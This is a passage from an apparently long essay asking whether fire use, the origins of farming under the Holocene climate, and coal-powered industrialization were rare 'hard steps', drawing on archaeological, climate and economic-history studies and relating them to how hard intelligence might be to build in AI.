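Something other than cooking could have supplied the energy for the earlier growth. Hominins were eating meat and seeds more than 2 million years ago, and both contain more energy than most wild fruit and leaves. They could also have sliced meat and pounded tubers. Zink and Lieberman found that preparing food with simple stone tools reduced the number of chews and the force they required, which might explain the small teeth and jaws without fire. Animal fat is another possible source. According to National Geographic, the feeding-time calculation cannot show whether animal protein and fat would have been enough, and Wrangham himself wanted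 better measurements of how fast primates digest raw animal food.

*Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* suggests that microbes partly digested food before human ancestors ate it. Part of its argument is that whatever started the growth of the brain must have been within the abilities of an animal with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and that leaving food to ferment takes less planning than keeping a fire. Eating more meat and pounding roots also take less planning than keeping a fire. On present evidence, cooking plausibly contributed to the later growth of the brain, but it is doubtful that cooking started the growth.

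### How clever does a fire user have to be?

Sandgathe reports that the primatologists Jill Pruetz and Thomas LaDuke separated three abilities: understanding how fire behaves well enough to stay near it; containing, feeding and extinguishing it; and starting it. The wild chimpanzees they watched in Senegal during the burning season stayed calm near wildfires and seemed to anticipate where the flames would go, so they may have had the first ability. In northern Australia, people have reported birds of prey picking up burning sticks and dropping them in unburnt grass, apparently to drive out prey. If these reports are right, even moving a fire to a useful place doesn't require a human-like brain.

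Chimpanzees also understand something about cooking. *Cognitive capacities for cooking in chimpanzees* (Warneken and Rosati, 2015) reports nine studies, which found that the animals preferred cooked food, would wait to get it, and would give up raw food to have it cooked. The researchers' "cooking device" was a container with a false bottom, which let them swap a raw piece for a cooked one. Live Science's *Chimp Chefs?* reports that the chimpanzees chose this device over one that left the food raw, and did so more often with experience. Some carried raw food across a room to the device or saved it for a later opportunity.

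Carrying the food tested the chimpanzees' self-control. They walk on their knuckles, so they often held the food in their mouths and, Scientific American reported, sometimes seemed to eat it almost by accident. An upright animal with free hands would have found carrying food easier. The experiments suggest that the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans had several of the mental abilities that cooking requires, long before anyone controlled fire. They don't show that chimpanzees could cook by themselves, since people supplied the device and did all the heating.

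Keeping a fire probably demands more, because the keeper has to collect fuel before it is needed and protect the fire from rain. *Early evidence of fire in south-western Europe* argues that controlling fire required a "complex mind" that could predict how the fire would behave and how much fuel it would use. Someone also has to tend the fire while others look for food, so Davis and colleagues think regular use required better social coordination. Making a fire also requires knowing that certain stones give sparks and that only some materials catch them, and having the foresight to carry both.

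These demands make it uncertain whether cooking led to advanced cognition or the reverse. Cornélio and colleagues think that advanced cognition probably led to fire and cooking. Both could be partly true. Fairly clever hominins could have learned to keep fires, and the cooked food could then have supported still larger brains. In that case, though, at least some of the growth in intelligence came before cooking and needs another explanation.

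### What engineers can skip

Using fire to change materials was necessary only for technology. People used fire to make glue for attaching stone points to wooden shafts, to make stone easier to work and, much later, to smelt metal. AI engineers inherit the resulting metals, glass and silicon chips.

If cooking mattered to the brain, it did so by helping to supply energy, and the same goes for meat, fat, pounding and fermentation. Engineers can ignore the dispute between these explanations because they have a much better energy supply. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimate that a human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts. The 122 billion additional neurons that a gorilla cannot eat enough to support would use about 35 watts. An energy shortage of this size could have kept apes from evolving larger brains for millions of years, but an ordinary wall socket can supply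 many times as much power. Computers may need far more power than brains to do similar work, but that is a matter of cost and has nothing to do with cooking.

If the cooking hypothesis is right, it slightly strengthens the evolutionary argument. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with the number of neurons expected for its size. If a lack of energy kept other apes from evolving such a brain, their failure to do so is not evidence that the design was hard to find. But counting neurons cannot show whether human thought also required an unusual change in how neurons are connected.

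Controlling fire may not have been a hard step for a clever land animal with hands. Early hominins had many opportunities to learn because wildfires are common in Africa, which now produces about 60 percent or more of the carbon that burning vegetation releases worldwide. They could learn in stages rather than through one great discovery, because each stage was useful before the next. A burnt landscape makes predators and prey easier to see, a borrowed flame gives warmth and light, and a fire that people can light themselves saves the effort of keeping one burning.

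The speed of progress also suggests that making fire was not a hard step. In Carter's model, a hard step typically takes hundreds of millions of years, even on planets that complete it in time. If the dates from Wonderwerk and Barnham are right, hominins went from using fire to making it in at most about 1.4 million years. Fire-making may also have been invented more than once. Davis and colleagues think that similar developments probably took place among the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa and of the Denisovans, an extinct human group, in Asia. But nobody has shown that these groups invented it independently, and they could have learned it from each other or inherited it from a common ancestor.

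The main reason for doubt is that nobody has seen wild chimpanzees keep a fire, even though some live among regular wildfires and they have hands and several of the abilities that cooking requires. They may lack the necessary planning and cooperation, or they may gain too little from the effort because they walk on their knuckles and sleep in trees. If planning was the obstacle, the difficult part of controlling fire was cognitive, and engineers would still have to find a way to build that ability into AI.

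## Stable climate, domesticable species and the repeated start of farming

People used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone smelted metal with it. Mining and smelting take time, so miners and smiths need other people to produce their food, and nearly all the societies that could support such specialists lived by farming. Farming needs a climate in which crops do not fail too often. It also needs plants and animals that people can domesticate, or change over many generations to suit human use.

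As far as anyone knows, all farming began within the past 12,000 years. It began in at least seven places whose people had no contact with one another.

### Impossible, then inevitable

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that climate explains both facts. They claim that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was too variable and dry and the air contained too little carbon dioxide, but that it was bound to spread in the long run once the ice age ended. The Holocene, the warm, stable period that followed, began about 11,600 years ago and continues today.

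The claim that farming was inevitable rests on competition between groups. Farmed land feeds more people than the same land used for hunting and gathering, so farmers come to outnumber their neighbours, who lose their land or take up farming themselves. Each improvement in farming has the same effect. Richerson and colleagues found only a few cases of societies going back, for example in southern Sweden and in the Great Basin of North America.

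The words "in the long run" make this claim hard to test. The Jōmon people of Japan had settled villages and large amounts of pottery 11,000 years ago, but the first unambiguous domesticated plants at their sites are only about 3,000 years old. The peoples of California and Australia had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. Both had begun to use wild plants more intensively around 4,000 years ago, so they may have been on the way to farming, but European conquest left no way to find out.

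### Why crops would have failed in the ice age

Scientists can estimate past temperatures from oxygen isotopes in the Greenland ice sheet, in places almost decade by decade. During the last ice age, the temperature there often rose or fell abruptly, and some warm or cold spikes lasted only 10 or 20 years. The sea temperature off central California also varied, by about 8 °C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene. *Global patterns of declining temperature variability from Last Glacial Maximum to Holocene* combines records from many parts of the world and finds that temperature variability fell by a factor of four after the coldest part of the ice age.

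During the last ice age, variation from year to year would have ruined harvests. Even today, bad weather destroys roughly 10 percent of a typical country's crops, and 10 to 40 percent in individual Mexican states. Richerson and colleagues estimate that the kinds of floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can feed people through a winter, but it helps much less through several bad years in a row. Hunter-gatherers cope better, because most years are good for some wild plant and they can switch to whichever is doing well.

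Slower climate swings, over centuries, would have interrupted domestication itself. Wild wheat and barley drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated plants keep them until harvest. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno et al., 2014) reports that this change took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal in wheat, barley and rice. In the ice age, the climate would often have changed before the process was complete, forcing the plants to grow somewhere else.

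This argument is weakest for the tropics. The estimate of once-a-decade disasters assumes that the variability of weather at lower latitudes increased about as much as it did in Greenland, but Rehfeld and colleagues found little change in temperature variability in the tropics. Rainfall there may still have been erratic, as Richerson and colleagues maintain, and rain matters more than temperature for tropical crops.

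Carbon dioxide was low everywhere during the ice age, so it is a better candidate for a worldwide obstacle. Plants build their tissues from it, and the air contained only about 190 parts per million, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Cunniff, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Yield responses of wild C3 and C4 crop progenitors to sub-ambient CO2*, grew the wild relatives of four early crops in sealed chambers at roughly 180 and 270 parts per million. At the higher level, wild einkorn wheat and barley produced about 50 percent more grain. Two wild millets, which have a mechanism for concentrating carbon dioxide in their leaves, produced only 10 to 15 percent more. In an earlier experiment by Piperno and colleagues, the wild ancestor of maize produced 180 percent more seed under early Holocene conditions than under ice-age ones, but the Holocene conditions were also warmer.

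These results do not show that farming was impossible. If yields rose by 50 percent, ice-age plants had been producing about two thirds as much grain as later ones. That is a serious handicap, but it still leaves grain to harvest. The handicap may also have been smaller than the experiment suggests, because Cunniff and colleagues grew modern plants for a single generation. They cite another experiment in which thale cress, a small weed, produced 35 percent more biomass after only five generations at low carbon dioxide. Wild cereals had many thousands of generations to adapt.

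Plants were also short of water. At the coldest point of the ice age, western Asia was up to 5 °C colder than today and may have had only half as much rain. Low carbon dioxide made the shortage worse, because plants had to open the pores in their leaves wider to take in enough of it and lost more water as a result.

The end of the ice age helps separate some of these causes. Between about 14,500 and 12,900 years ago, during a warm spell, the Natufian people of the eastern Mediterranean lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. They went back to a more mobile life when the cold returned for about 1,300 years, during the Younger Dryas. Carbon dioxide continued to rise throughout, so a lack of it cannot explain the change. Richerson and colleagues conclude that the unstable climate was a separate obstacle to farming, though the cold and drought could have had the same effect.

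"Impossible" may therefore be too strong. People in the ice age certainly ate wild cereals. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* (2024) discusses finds from a site in Iran more than 40,000 years old. *Let's go fishing* (2021) reports growing evidence that people cultivated wild plants before the ice age ended. But nobody has found an ice-age society that lived mainly on crops.

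### Where farming began, and how we know the origins were separate

The table lists the seven best-established origins and two disputed ones. Larson and colleagues count 11 or more. They find two main periods of domestication, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

| Region | Early crops | Approximate start, years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent (south-west Asia) | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas | 11,500 |
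| Central Mexico | Squash, then maize and beans | 10,000 for squash, 9,000 for maize |
| North China | Millets | At least 8,500 |
| South China | Rice | At least 8,000 |
| Andes | Potatoes, quinoa | At least 5,000 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder, squash | 6,000–4,500 |
| Africa south of the Sahara | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,000–4,500 |
| New Guinea highlands (disputed) | Taro | Perhaps 7,000 or more |
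| Lowland South America (disputed) | Root crops | Perhaps 9,000 or more |

The dates depend on what counts as farming. People in Mexico grew squash for thousands of years while they still lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and people in the Fertile Crescent cultivated wild cereals for centuries before the plants became domesticated.

Archaeologists think these origins were independent for two main reasons. The first crops found in each region were local plants, and none of the regions had farming neighbours at the time. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers and goosefoot about 6,000 years ago, but maize from Mexico did not arrive until about 2,000 years ago. If the idea of farming had come from Mexico, we might expect Mexican seeds to have come with it. Geneticists can also compare a crop's DNA with that of wild plants to find out where people domesticated it. This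 evidence can mislead, because crops crossbreed with wild relatives as they spread and can then look as if people had domesticated them several times.

Some regions remain uncertain because the evidence is thin. The case for New Guinea depended for a long time on ancient ditches with no settlements beside them. *Unravelling domestication* (2025) reports that coffee, the cereal t'ef and finger millet seem to have originated as crops in the Ethiopian highlands, but few ancient plant remains survive to show how this happened. The seven main origins are secure enough for the argument here, which needs only three or four.

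### What repeated origins can and cannot show

Seven groups of people with different plants, tools and customs began farming within about 7,000 years of one another, so the invention itself probably did not require extraordinary luck.

The timing suggests that the climate mattered too. Richerson and colleagues assume that people with fully modern abilities had lived through about 30,000 years of the ice age before the Holocene began 11,600 years ago. If farming had been equally likely to start at any time in those 41,600 years, the chance that all four main Old World origins would fall in the last 11,600 would be (11,600/41,600)⁴, or about 1 in 165. The calculation leaves out the three American origins because people reached the Americas too late in the ice age to have much time to farm before it ended. It also doesn't account for the growth of population and knowledge, which would have made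 later dates more likely whatever the climate did. Even so, it supports the idea that something changed at about the start of the Holocene.

But if all seven groups were responding to the same change in climate, they were independent tests only of whether people will farm once the climate allows it. Together they were a single test of whether a planet will have such a climate, and that test had to succeed, because people who write about the origins of farming nearly always live in societies that farm. Even if only one inhabited planet in a million ever has a climate like the Holocene, farming might still begin seven times on that planet.

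### The warm period 125,000 years ago

Although we have only one planet to study, its previous warm period provides a little more evidence. For the past million years, ice ages and warm periods have alternated in a cycle of roughly 100,000 years. The last warm period before ours began about 130,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* had already existed for well over 100,000 years. If a warm, stable climate were enough, people should have begun farming then.

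Archaeologists have found no sign that anyone did, or even that anyone had the tools needed to rely heavily on plants. A few gardens could have disappeared without trace, but successful farming would be hard to miss. In the Holocene it spread from the Fertile Crescent to the Atlantic coast of Europe in a few thousand years.

Perhaps nobody farmed in the last warm period because conditions were less suitable than they are in ours. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica shows a short, sharp peak of warmth in each of the four warm periods before the Holocene, whereas the Holocene has stayed at a steady level for 11,600 years. An ice core from Greenland also suggests that the climate varied more in the last warm period than it does now, but that ice may have been disturbed as it flowed. Other records, however, suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, which is nearly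 as long as the Holocene so far. Carbon dioxide also stayed high for about 20,000 years, so a shortage of it cannot explain why nobody farmed.

Richerson and colleagues think it more likely that the people of that time lacked the necessary mental abilities or culture. This keeps their theory viable, but it makes a good climate necessary and not sufficient. Which of the two was missing also matters for AI. If people lacked only inherited knowledge about plants and tools, their minds could have been as capable as ours. If their brains worked differently, then part of the delay was cognitive. The climate record cannot settle this, so evidence about the long lag between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first cities has to come from elsewhere.

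There may also have been too few people in too few places. *Homo sapiens* then lived mainly in Africa and the neighbouring part of Asia. If each region had a 30 percent chance of starting to farm in 10,000 years of good climate, the chance that at least one would start would be 97 percent with ten inhabited regions, but only 51 percent with two. In the Holocene, people south of the Sahara took more than 6,000 years to begin farming, so a warm period of 10,000 years would have left them little time to spare. The absence of farming 125,000 years ago is therefore real evidence against the claim that climate was the only obstacle, but only weak evidence against the claim that it was an important one.

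### Rival explanations

Some archaeologists have proposed that farming began because the population had slowly grown until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues reply that human populations grow far too fast for this to take tens of thousands of years. They use the standard equation for growth with limited resources,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the population density, K is the highest density that the land can support, and r is the rate of growth when food is plentiful. Suppose that a population starts at 1 percent of K and that r is only 1 percent per year. It reaches 99 percent of K in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading across the whole of the Old World would fill it in about 1,400 years, if the land could support one person per square kilometre. Hunter-gatherers must therefore have been short of food many times during the ice age,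 and they did not become farmers. This is a strong objection to population growth as an explanation of the timing, though hunger could still have given people a reason to farm once the climate allowed it.

Other archaeologists think that the return of cold in the Younger Dryas forced the Natufians to plant the cereals they could no longer gather. This may be right for the Fertile Crescent, but the last ice age had about 15 similar cold spells, none of which led to farming, and most later origins of farming happened without a cold spell. *Uncooling the planet* (2025) suggests that, besides the rise in carbon dioxide, the disappearance of many large mammals gave people a reason to turn to plants.

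Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, proposes that the important change was that the seasons became more extreme. About 12,000 years ago, slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt had made the difference between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. People who had plenty of food in one season and almost none in another had a reason to store it, and they had to stay near their stores. Once they had settled, they could take up farming much more easily.

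A simple model shows why people might settle even if it meant eating less. A band can live on a hill that provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. A valley nearby provides nothing in July but 1 − σ + γ in December. If the band moves between them, it gets the better place in each season. If it stays on the hill and stores food, it eats exactly 1 unit in each. Matranga assumes that a band's welfare is the sum of the logarithms of what it eats in the two seasons, so that a hungry season does more harm than a season of plenty does good. The band is then better off settling when

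(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1.

If γ = 0.2 and the climate is mild, with σ = 0.3, the left side is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, so the band keeps moving. With σ = 0.6, it is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the band settles, even though its food falls from 2.2 units a year to 2.

Skeletons fit this prediction fairly well. Hunter-gatherers in the central Ohio Valley averaged about 165 cm in height and 11 Harris lines, which are marks left in the bones when a child's growth stops and restarts. The first farmers there were about 3 cm shorter but had only four lines. They seem to have eaten less overall but starved less often.

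Matranga also compared dates of farming with a computer reconstruction of past climates. Where the difference between summer and winter temperatures was 8 °C larger, people took up farming about 1,500 years earlier. The estimated chance that a place would invent farming in a given 500-year period was about 1 in 2,600 with average seasons and 1 in 77 with the most extreme ones. These estimates are very uncertain because they depend on only seven inventions. Matranga tested four predictions about the order of events against the archaeological record in seven regions, and 22 of the 28 results agreed. In Mexico, contrary to the theory, people began growing crops before they settled down or stored much food.

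Matranga has a good objection to the idea that farming only needed a warm climate: people had lived in warm places near the equator for tens of thousands of years without farming. Richerson and colleagues can answer that carbon dioxide was low there too. But Matranga's theory, that strong seasons led people to store food and storage led to farming, doesn't easily explain why farming didn't start in the warm period before the last ice age. The Earth's orbit was more elongated then, and seasons in the Northern Hemisphere were at least as extreme as they were 12,000 years ago, so people should have been under the same pressure.

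The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argued in 2013 that farming also needed a new idea of property. Mobile hunter-gatherers usually share what they catch, so anyone who spent months tending a field would have had to give away most of the harvest. Private ownership would solve this, but it is hard to enforce when food consists of roaming animals and scattered plants, so it was not practical until there was something like farming. In their simulations, farming and private property could occasionally develop together, because crops, houses and tame animals are easy to mark off and defend. They considered this unlikely even in a good climate. However, farming had several separate origins, which limits how unlikely it can have been. Storage may have helped, since stored food is easier to own than wild animals.

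These explanations are compatible, and according to *Let's go fishing*, researchers still do not agree on the causes. The disagreement matters less for the question of rarity, because whether the trigger was stability, carbon dioxide or stronger seasons, people in several regions responded to it by starting to farm independently.

### Was the Earth lucky in its plants and animals?

Farming requires suitable species as well as a good climate. The geographer Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that such species were scarce and very unevenly distributed. He counted 148 wild species of large land mammal as candidates for domestication, meaning plant-eaters and omnivores with an average weight of more than 45 kg. People domesticated only 14 of them. For plants, he used the geographer Mark Blumler's list of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds.

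| Region | Large mammals | Domesticated | Large-seeded grasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and North Africa | 72 | 13 | 39 |
| Africa south of the Sahara | 51 | 0 | 4 |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 | 11 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Diamond thought that people could domesticate an animal only if it met every one of several conditions. It had to be easy to feed, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic easily, and live in herds with a leader whose place people could take. Zebras bite and have never become common farm animals, although Europeans in Africa tried to tame them.

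One objection is that we know which species are domesticable mainly because people domesticated them. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was large and dangerous, and if nobody had tamed it, we might now think it impossible to domesticate. Breeders in Siberia made wild-type silver foxes friendly within a few decades by breeding only from the tamest. People may also have reduced the number of candidates. The Americas lost most of their large mammals, including horses, around the end of the ice age, probably in part because of hunting.

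The objection is stronger for plants. The wild ancestor of maize has small ears with a few hard seeds and looks so unlike maize that botanists long disagreed about whether the two were closely related. The best evidence comes from comparing crop ancestors with plants that nobody domesticated. *Cereal progenitors differ in stand harvest characteristics from related wild grasses* (Preece, Clamp and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ancestors of the Fertile Crescent's cereals do not consistently yield more than related wild grasses when each plant grows without competition. Researchers had expected the first farmers to have chosen the most productive plants. Usable plants cannot have been very rare, since people have domesticated about 2,500 plant species from 160 families to some degree, about 250 of them fully, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*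 (2021).

Matranga found that places with more domesticable plants took up farming earlier, even after accounting for the seasons. The ice ages may also have affected which plants were available. *Seed size effects on plant establishment under low atmospheric CO2* (2022) suggests that low carbon dioxide over the past few million years favoured plants with larger seeds, which would have been more attractive to early farmers. If so, the same conditions that delayed farming also made it easier to start later. This is speculative, and squash, potatoes and taro show that people could have started with plants not grown for large grains.

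The American civilizations are the clearest evidence that large domesticated animals were not essential. People there domesticated only the llama and the alpaca, which Diamond counts as one species, both in the Andes. The peoples of Mexico had dogs and turkeys but no animal that could carry a load or pull a plough, yet they built cities of tens of thousands of people or more, kept written records and made accurate calendars. In the Andes, people governed an empire thousands of kilometres long and worked copper, gold and bronze. Larson and colleagues note that crops came thousands of years before domesticated animals in the Americas, whereas the animals came first in Africa, Arabia and India, so neither order was required.

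No American society had built machines or used energy on a large scale by 1492, and we cannot know whether any would have. Without oxen or horses, farmers had to do all their own digging and hauling, which probably slowed them down. This suggests that large animals speed up the development of technology, but it doesn't show that technology requires them.

### A window that has opened more than once

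Farming was not a hard step in Carter's sense, because each of the seven main regions began farming within about 7,000 years of the start of the Holocene. Even if we count from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, farming took only about 290,000 years to begin.

The Holocene climate is best described as an environmental window, and one that recurs, since warm periods return about every 100,000 years. If our ancestors had not been ready to farm 11,600 years ago, their descendants would probably have had another chance. That chance might not have been as good, because the Holocene may have been unusually long and steady.

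The severe climate that delayed farming is recent by geological standards. Over the past 14 million years, the Earth has cooled by several degrees and its climate has become more variable. A tool-using species that evolved before this cooling might have been able to farm almost at once, although no ice core goes back far enough to show how stable those earlier climates were from one decade to the next. A climate suitable for farming does not seem to be a rare accident, at least on Earth.

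A stable climate would be a try-once condition on a planet whose orbit, tilt or supply of carbon dioxide kept its climate permanently unstable. We cannot use the history of farming to estimate how common such planets are.

Domesticable species were partly a try-once condition for each continent, because people there could use only what had evolved nearby. Australia had few suitable species. But a planet needs only one region with suitable plants, since farming spreads from where it begins, and the Earth had at least seven. A planet would be harder to farm if its land plants stored no food in seeds, roots or fruit. But storing food helps plants survive bad seasons and gives their offspring a start, so it probably isn't unique to the Earth.

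The people of California and Australia who never farmed had the same kind of mind as those who did, so farming was necessary for technology but not for intelligence. If stable climates or good crops were rare, that would not be evidence that minds are hard to design.

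## Coal, oil and ores

Farming societies had cities, writing and metal tools for about 5,000 years before any of them built a useful steam engine. A clever species might stay at that stage permanently if its planet had no coal or oil to burn, or no ores rich enough to smelt. How likely this is depends on how much coal contributed to industrialization, whether industrialization could have happened without it, and how easily a planet forms such deposits.

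### What a wood economy can supply

Before people burned much coal, they got most of their heat from wood and most of their mechanical power from human and animal muscle. Wood, food and fodder all need land. The historian E. A. Wrigley pointed out in a VoxEU article that plants also capture less than 0.5 percent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the ground. He calls a society with these limits an organic economy. It can burn more wood only by giving up fields and pasture, or by cutting trees faster than they grow back.

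Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, estimated how much woodland England would have needed to replace its coal. He assumed that an acre of woodland, cut no faster than it regrows, yields as much heat each year as one ton of coal. Replacing the roughly 11.2 million tons mined in 1800 would have taken 11.2 million acres of extra woodland, or 35 percent of the country's 32 million acres. The share would have been 13 percent in 1750 and 150 percent in 1850.

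The result depends heavily on the assumed yield. The economists Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, used modern measurements of managed woodland to estimate that an acre yields wood equivalent to 0.87 tons of coal, which would raise the figure for 1800 to 40 percent. Warde (2025), in *The rise of coal*, started from the wood England was burning and concluded that trees would have had to cover the whole country, which implies a yield of only about a third of a ton per acre. At any of these yields, England could not have grown enough wood to replace the coal it was burning by 1850.

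Iron makers faced the same limit because they smelted ore with charcoal, which is made from wood. Britain made 180,000 tonnes of iron in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, Britain could have made at most 1.25 million tonnes a year with charcoal, even with half its land under trees for the iron industry alone. On the same assumptions, the output of 1800 would have needed only about 7 percent of the land. So charcoal could have supplied enough iron for the early Industrial Revolution, but not for the railway age.

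### Did industrialization depend on coal?

Wrigley thinks coal was necessary for the Industrial Revolution, though not sufficient. Earlier periods of growth had stopped when land ran short, and in his view coal allowed this one to continue. Between the 1560s and the 1850s, annual energy use per person in England and Wales rose from 19 to 96 gigajoules, and the amount supplied by coal rose from 2 to 89.

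The historian Kenneth Pomeranz used coal to help explain why Europe industrialized before China. Britain had coal close to its busiest towns and ports, while China's main deposits lay far from its richest regions. The economic historian Robert Allen argued that coal also affected what people invented. Because labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, it was profitable to develop machines that burned coal to save labour. In most other countries, the same machines would have lost money.

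The first steam engines fit Allen's account well. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Warde explains that it used so much fuel that it paid only at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. Its use there gave engineers decades to improve it. If this was the only practical way to develop an efficient engine, a planet without coal might never get one, however much wood it had.

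Other economic historians think coal mattered much less. Clark and Jacks estimated that if England had imported all its coal by sea, with shipping priced at the Newcastle to London rate, the extra expense would have been about 3.9 percent of national income. They also considered a Europe with no coal, where English households burned firewood from the Baltic. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of at most 2 percent of national income by the 1860s. Industry would have lost at least another 4 percent if it had used as much energy as before, but they expect that iron making would have moved closer to the forests instead.

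These estimates are better evidence about what would have happened if the coal had been somewhere else than if there had been none. Clark and Jacks admit that heavy demand would probably have raised the price of Baltic wood, and they call their conclusion about a Europe without coal only "an interesting suggestion". They also take the technology of the time as given, so they do not address Allen's point that cheap coal made the steam engine worth developing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers an answer to that point, arguing that without coal, inventors would have put their ingenuity into replacing it. He also points out that the Dutch could burn peat, use windmills and import coal, so a lack of domestic coal cannot explain why they industrialized later than Belgium.

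The most thorough test of the importance of coal is by Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*. They collected the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 and measured how far each was from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. If the new technologies made coal valuable, cities near coalfields should have started to grow faster than others once those technologies appeared, but not before. In simplified form, their model is

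ln Pᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β Dₜ ln Cᵢ + other factors,

where Pᵢₜ is the population of city i in year t, aᵢ allows for lasting differences between cities, and bₜ allows for growth that all cities shared. Cᵢ measures how close the city is to coal, and Dₜ is 1 after the chosen starting date and 0 before it. The number β then shows how much more closeness to coal mattered after that date. The other factors include climate, soil, distance from the coast and the changing borders of states.

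People may have opened coalfields because a nearby city would buy the coal, which would make coal look more important than it was. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore repeated the analysis using each city's distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, about 359 to 299 million years ago, which often contain coal and formed long before there were cities. They found that coal made little difference to city size before 1750 and a large difference afterwards, though the effect appeared later outside Britain. In their preferred estimate, coal-using technologies account for about 60 percent of the growth in Europe's city population from 1750 to 1900.

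The timing is convincing, but the 60 percent estimate calls for caution. The estimate defines C as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres to the nearest coalfield, and models a Europe without coal by setting ln C to zero. This places every city 10,000 km from the nearest coalfield, much farther than any European city was. A different scale would have given a different percentage. Also, without coal, some of the people who moved to coal towns would have moved to other towns instead.

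*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that closeness to coal explained little of where industry grew. It grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. This is compatible with the European study, because textile mills ran largely on water power in those decades, and even English counties without coal were closer to it than most of Europe was. Coal could also have mattered earlier, as a source of cheap heat for the metal trades where people learned mechanical skills.

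Wrigley himself says that coal mattered mainly for keeping the Industrial Revolution going, not for starting it, and the evidence fits this well. Without coal, Britain would probably have had water-powered mills and better machines, but not the industrial growth of the mid-nineteenth century. The important issue for whether a species can ever build computers is whether growth without coal would have stopped or only slowed.

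### Industry without fossil fuels

Water power shows how far a society could get and where it would run into trouble. The table uses Fernihough and O'Rourke's figures for the power installed in Britain, and separates steam from all other sources, mostly water.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Other sources (horsepower) | Share of steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 185,000 | 47% |
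| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 | 90% |

For the first few decades, steam supplied less power than other sources. Those sources were still growing in 1870, but far too slowly to replace steam. They might have grown faster without steam, although the best sites for water wheels are limited and often far from towns.

Electricity offers a way around this last problem, because it can carry the power of a river to a distant town. Michael Faraday demonstrated the principle of the electric generator in 1831 with magnets and copper, which take very little fuel to make. A society with charcoal iron, copper wire and water wheels could in principle have built generators without coal. Norway and Switzerland later ran much of their industry on hydroelectricity, but they built their first power stations with machines and materials from a world that already burned coal.

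Charcoal can also support more industry than Britain's experience suggests. Brazil still makes several million tonnes of iron a year with it, mostly from eucalyptus plantations. A society with more forest per person than Britain would run short of wood much later. Clark and Jacks calculated that the forests around the Baltic and in eastern Canada could have replaced all the coal that English households burned. Worldwide, coal overtook wood and other plant fuels only in the late nineteenth century, according to an estimate cited in Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*.

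Farmers also do not need engines to free other people for industrial work. England's population roughly doubled between 1600 and 1800, while the number of people working on the land hardly changed. The share of workers in farming fell from about 70 percent to less than 40 percent, even though farmers still used animals and hand tools. Coal gave them some indirect help by heating the kilns that made lime for their fields and by saving land that would otherwise have been needed for firewood.

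Researchers who study recovery from a global catastrophe have asked whether survivors could industrialize again, now that people have mined much of the coal that was easiest to reach. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, in his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, thinks this would be very difficult without fossil fuels, though perhaps not impossible, and that survivors would have the best chance in places like Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast rivers and large forests. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), is more optimistic about recovery because survivors would inherit domesticated crops, books and ruins full of refined metal. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery is likely, but he is concerned enough about fuel to recommend leaving easily reached coal in the ground.

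They disagree partly because every large country that industrialized early used fossil fuels, so there are no examples of doing it without them. Their reasons for optimism also apply only partly to a species industrializing for the first time. Survivors would know that generators and engines work and could aim for them directly. A species on a planet without coal would have to discover this through steps that were each worthwhile on their own. But it might have a very long time to do so. If growth without coal were a hundred times slower, two centuries of progress would take 20,000 years, which is still short compared with the history of *Homo sapiens*. Fossil fuels probably made industrialization much faster, and perhaps much more likely within a given period, but we do not know that technology is impossible without them.

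### How coal and oil form

Coal begins as dead plants, usually in a swamp, where water keeps out the oxygen that most decay requires. The partly rotted plants build up as peat. If the ground keeps sinking, mud and sand cover the peat, and over millions of years heat and pressure turn it into coal. So to form coal, a planet needs land plants, a wet climate and ground that sinks slowly for a long time. For early miners to use it, some of the coal must also return near the surface, which happens when the land rises or the rock above wears away.

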